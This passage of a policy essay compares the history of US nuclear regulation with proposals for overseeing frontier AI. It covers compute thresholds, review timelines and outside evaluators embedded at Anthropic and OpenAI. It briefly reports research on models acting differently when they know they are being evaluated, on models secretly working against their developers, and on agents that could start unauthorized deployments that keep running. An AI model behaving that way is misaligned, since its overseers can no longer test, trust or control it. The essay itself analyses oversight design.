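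The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models for the federal government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. He made it the industry's main government contact for testing, which is done under voluntary agreements, and told it to evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also told it to enhance American innovation and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

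The center therefore both tests and promotes AI, but it doesn't have a dual mandate in the AEC's sense because it can't license a model or block its release, and companies can ignore its findings. It would face the AEC's conflict if Congress gave it the power to block releases without removing its duty to promote AI. The AEC resisted regulating the hot water that reactors discharged because it feared helping coal plants, and a center with both duties might similarly hesitate to require a test that Chinese developers could skip.

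### Uranium and chips

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Critics of the comparison often object that AI is digital and so spreads too easily. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that all computation needs hardware, space and energy, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble those on nuclear equipment.

The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill depends on this idea. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, the bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One Nvidia H100, a common training chip, might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it would take almost 8,000 years to reach that total. About 29,000 of them could do it in 100 days, but the building that housed them would draw tens of megawatts, so a regulator could find it.

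The resemblance between nuclear power and frontier AI is much weaker after training. A reactor needs fuel for as long as it runs, so blueprints without uranium are harmless. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, points out that criminals could misuse AI from any ordinary-looking office.

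The threshold also goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a given bomb design doesn't fall every year. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Chips are therefore a good way to find the companies that need watching, but regulators can't rely on them to contain what those companies make.

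### Owners, soldiers and secrets

The American government owned the first reactors and nearly everything that went into them, while private companies have built frontier AI from the start. Röhrlich lists this difference among the common objections to the nuclear comparison. It rules out the AEC of 1946 as a precedent, since that agency had hardly anyone to regulate. But it makes the NRC a better match, because the NRC has always dealt with private owners who know more about their plants than it does and can complain to Congress.

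Nuclear technology and AI both matter to the armed forces, and the AEC was least independent on military decisions. In 1974 Congress could give power stations to one agency and bombs to another. A general-purpose model would be much harder to divide that way, because a system that finds security holes for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Röhrlich warns against exaggerating this difference, since most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the peaceful uses ended. Still, nearly every decision to license a frontier model would involve a possible military asset, and presidents are unlikely to leave such decisions to a commission.

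People already discuss AI's dangers in public, so the RSIS commentary argues that AI doesn't need the ironclad secrecy that surrounded the bomb. But the company usually owns the evidence about a particular model and has commercial reasons to keep it private. The AEC hid its advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor from the public, but the AEC itself had read them. An AI company could keep similar doubts from the government as well.

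### Can anyone measure whether a model is safe?

The NRC can ask whether the metal around a reactor's fuel would stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident, but nobody has an equivalent number for an AI model. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, gave several reasons in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require the model's weights. The software around a model can also make a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a licence based on tests of the model alone might not cover the product that people use.

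Unlike a pressure vessel, some AI models behave differently when they are being inspected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects what they do.

However, nuclear engineers were once nearly as uncertain. In 1957 the AEC's experts could only guess at the chance of a major accident, and by 1971 they had hardly tested emergency cooling. The young AEC is therefore a better comparison on measurement than today's NRC, but not an encouraging one, because it tended to give reactors the benefit of the doubt when evidence was missing.

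The AEC had one advantage over an AI regulator: it ran the national laboratories where much of the country's reactor expertise was, and some of its most damaging critics worked in them. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that sell them, at salaries no agency could match. The NRC depends on its licensees for facts about their plants, but an AI regulator might depend on the companies it regulates for the basic science too.

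### What would an 18-month review have meant?

AI companies replace their best models far faster than utilities replace reactors. Suppose each of OpenAI's main releases since June 2025 had needed an 18-month review, the limit Trump set for new reactors, starting on the day the model actually came out. The July 2026 entry uses the date that Apollo Research's *Scheming research* gives for that model's system card, and the last two entries rely on OpenAI's announcements.

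| Model | Actual release | Release after an 18-month review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | February 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | May 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | June 2027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | January 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second half of 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | May 2028 |

This count is a minimum because it leaves out several intermediate and specialized versions. None of the six would be available yet. OpenAI's newest legal model would be o3, which it released in April 2025, before the rule began. The regulator would have six overlapping reviews open, most of them for models OpenAI had already superseded. Americans could also download unreviewed foreign models, which they can't do with reactors.

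A fairer comparison adjusts for how long the product lasts. Eighteen months is a little under 4 per cent of a reactor's 40-year licence. The six models came out about three months apart, and the same share of three months is three to four days. If a model stays in use for a year, the same share is about two weeks.

No agency could do a serious safety review in two weeks if it started from nothing. An agency could do more if it already knew the developer's earlier models. The NRC, for example, reviewed NuScale's second design much faster than the first. An agency could also license the developer's procedures instead of each model, or begin its review during training.

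Another reason to begin oversight early is that a model can cause harm inside the lab before its developer applies to release it, whereas a reactor can't melt down before anyone loads the fuel. A licence required only at release wouldn't address this danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would keep running without permission, but couldn't have made these deployments hard to shut down.

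A regulator could instead adapt the old two-step reactor procedure, requiring one permit before a very large training run and another before release. But as the Fermi case showed, it is hard to refuse the second permit once a company has spent the money.

### Inspectors inside the labs

In September 2026, while Congress argued, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

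The nearest nuclear equivalent is the resident inspector, whom the NRC placed at every operating site after Three Mile Island. The arrangements look similar except in how they handle findings the company would rather not publish.

| Question | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that they come? | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
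| What can they see? | Almost anything in the plant | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever the agreed scope covers |
| Who controls publication? | The NRC | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | The assessors, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Who can act on a danger? | The NRC, which can shut the plant | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools. It can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. The NRC also keeps reactor companies' trade secrets out of public documents, but a company has to request this and the NRC decides whether to grant it.

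METR soon had to publish under these terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That worry is legitimate, but readers still have to take METR's word for much of the argument. METR was allowed to tell them so, a disclosure the AEC did not allow its reactor advisers to make in 1956.

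OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. The company announced four assessors in November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research has six people there for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

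OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can learn from its staff. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant would struggle to do the job under that restriction. Apollo also can't publish employees' statements unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

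OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for an exploitable security hole, but less so for an embarrassing conclusion.

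Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He is right about authority, and the NRC's practice of moving its inspectors every few years supports his concern about social ties. But he underrates publicity. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. METR also has a kind of independence that the NRC has probably lost, since no president can dismiss METR's staff.

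Access isn't enough in either case. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse could go where they liked, and they saw the boric acid but didn't recognize what it meant. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of entry and an agency to rule on redactions would remove most of the difference between these evaluators and the NRC's inspectors.

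### Is this the wrong precedent?

Röhrlich reports the more basic objection that AI has had no Hiroshima and that some experts see no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk. She doesn't think the bombings settled matters as simply as people assume, since the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. In her account, governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Backovsky and Bryson go further and argue that differences between the technologies matter less than the autonomy, legitimacy and technical skill that made the IAEA work. They cite its director's refusal in 2003 to support American claims about Iraqi weapons.

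The AEC's conflict of interest and secrecy and the NRC's vacant commission seats had nothing to do with nuclear technology, and any regulator could have the same problems. But the technology matters a great deal when a regulator has to set thresholds, measure safety or finish a review on time.

A second objection is that licensing protects the companies that are already ahead. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run at the bill's threshold would cost about $140 million. The NRC charges an average of about $85 million in total to certify a reactor design and grant a combined licence. A review that expensive would add about 60 per cent to a newcomer's costs, while OpenAI would barely notice. Rules written around today's models could also shut out different ones, as the NRC's rules for water-cooled reactors shut out other designs. Congress could avoid the cost problem by paying for reviews itself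 or charging according to revenue. The problem of outdated rules is harder to solve because nobody knows what the next kind of model will look like. Some people suspected Altman of wanting a licence to keep out competitors, but he later opposed government approval.

Whether an AI agency would repeat the NRC's delays depends largely on what happens when it fails to decide. A licensing law keeps a product off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas under the Senate draft a developer could release a model unless the agency stopped it. The Senate draft's approach suits a fast industry much better, but it would also let a president who dislikes regulation disable the agency by leaving it without staff or commissioners.

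Political pressure on an AI regulator may also run opposite to the pressure on the NRC, whose officials learned to fear blame for an accident more than blame for delay. AI officials would hear constantly about the race with China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has already warned Congress not to smother American innovation. They might end up acting more like the AEC commissioners who approved the Fermi reactor.

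Drug and aviation regulators avoid some of these problems. The Food and Drug Administration often approves drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because it relies on trials in people, which begin with small groups and expand. AI developers could release models in similar stages. The agency also aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six for urgent ones. Aviation has a separate board to investigate accidents, and in 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel. Presidents could already dismiss the heads of both agencies at will, so Congress could copy either design without worrying about *Slaughter*.

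Drug and aviation regulators, though, learn from harm that happens fairly often. A trial with several thousand patients will reveal a common side effect, and airlines operate so many flights that a rare fault eventually appears. Even so, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded it. Drug trials and flight records are good models for regulating the everyday harms of AI. To prevent a disaster that must not happen even once, a regulator has to work from calculations, partial tests and near misses, as nuclear regulators have done since the 1950s.
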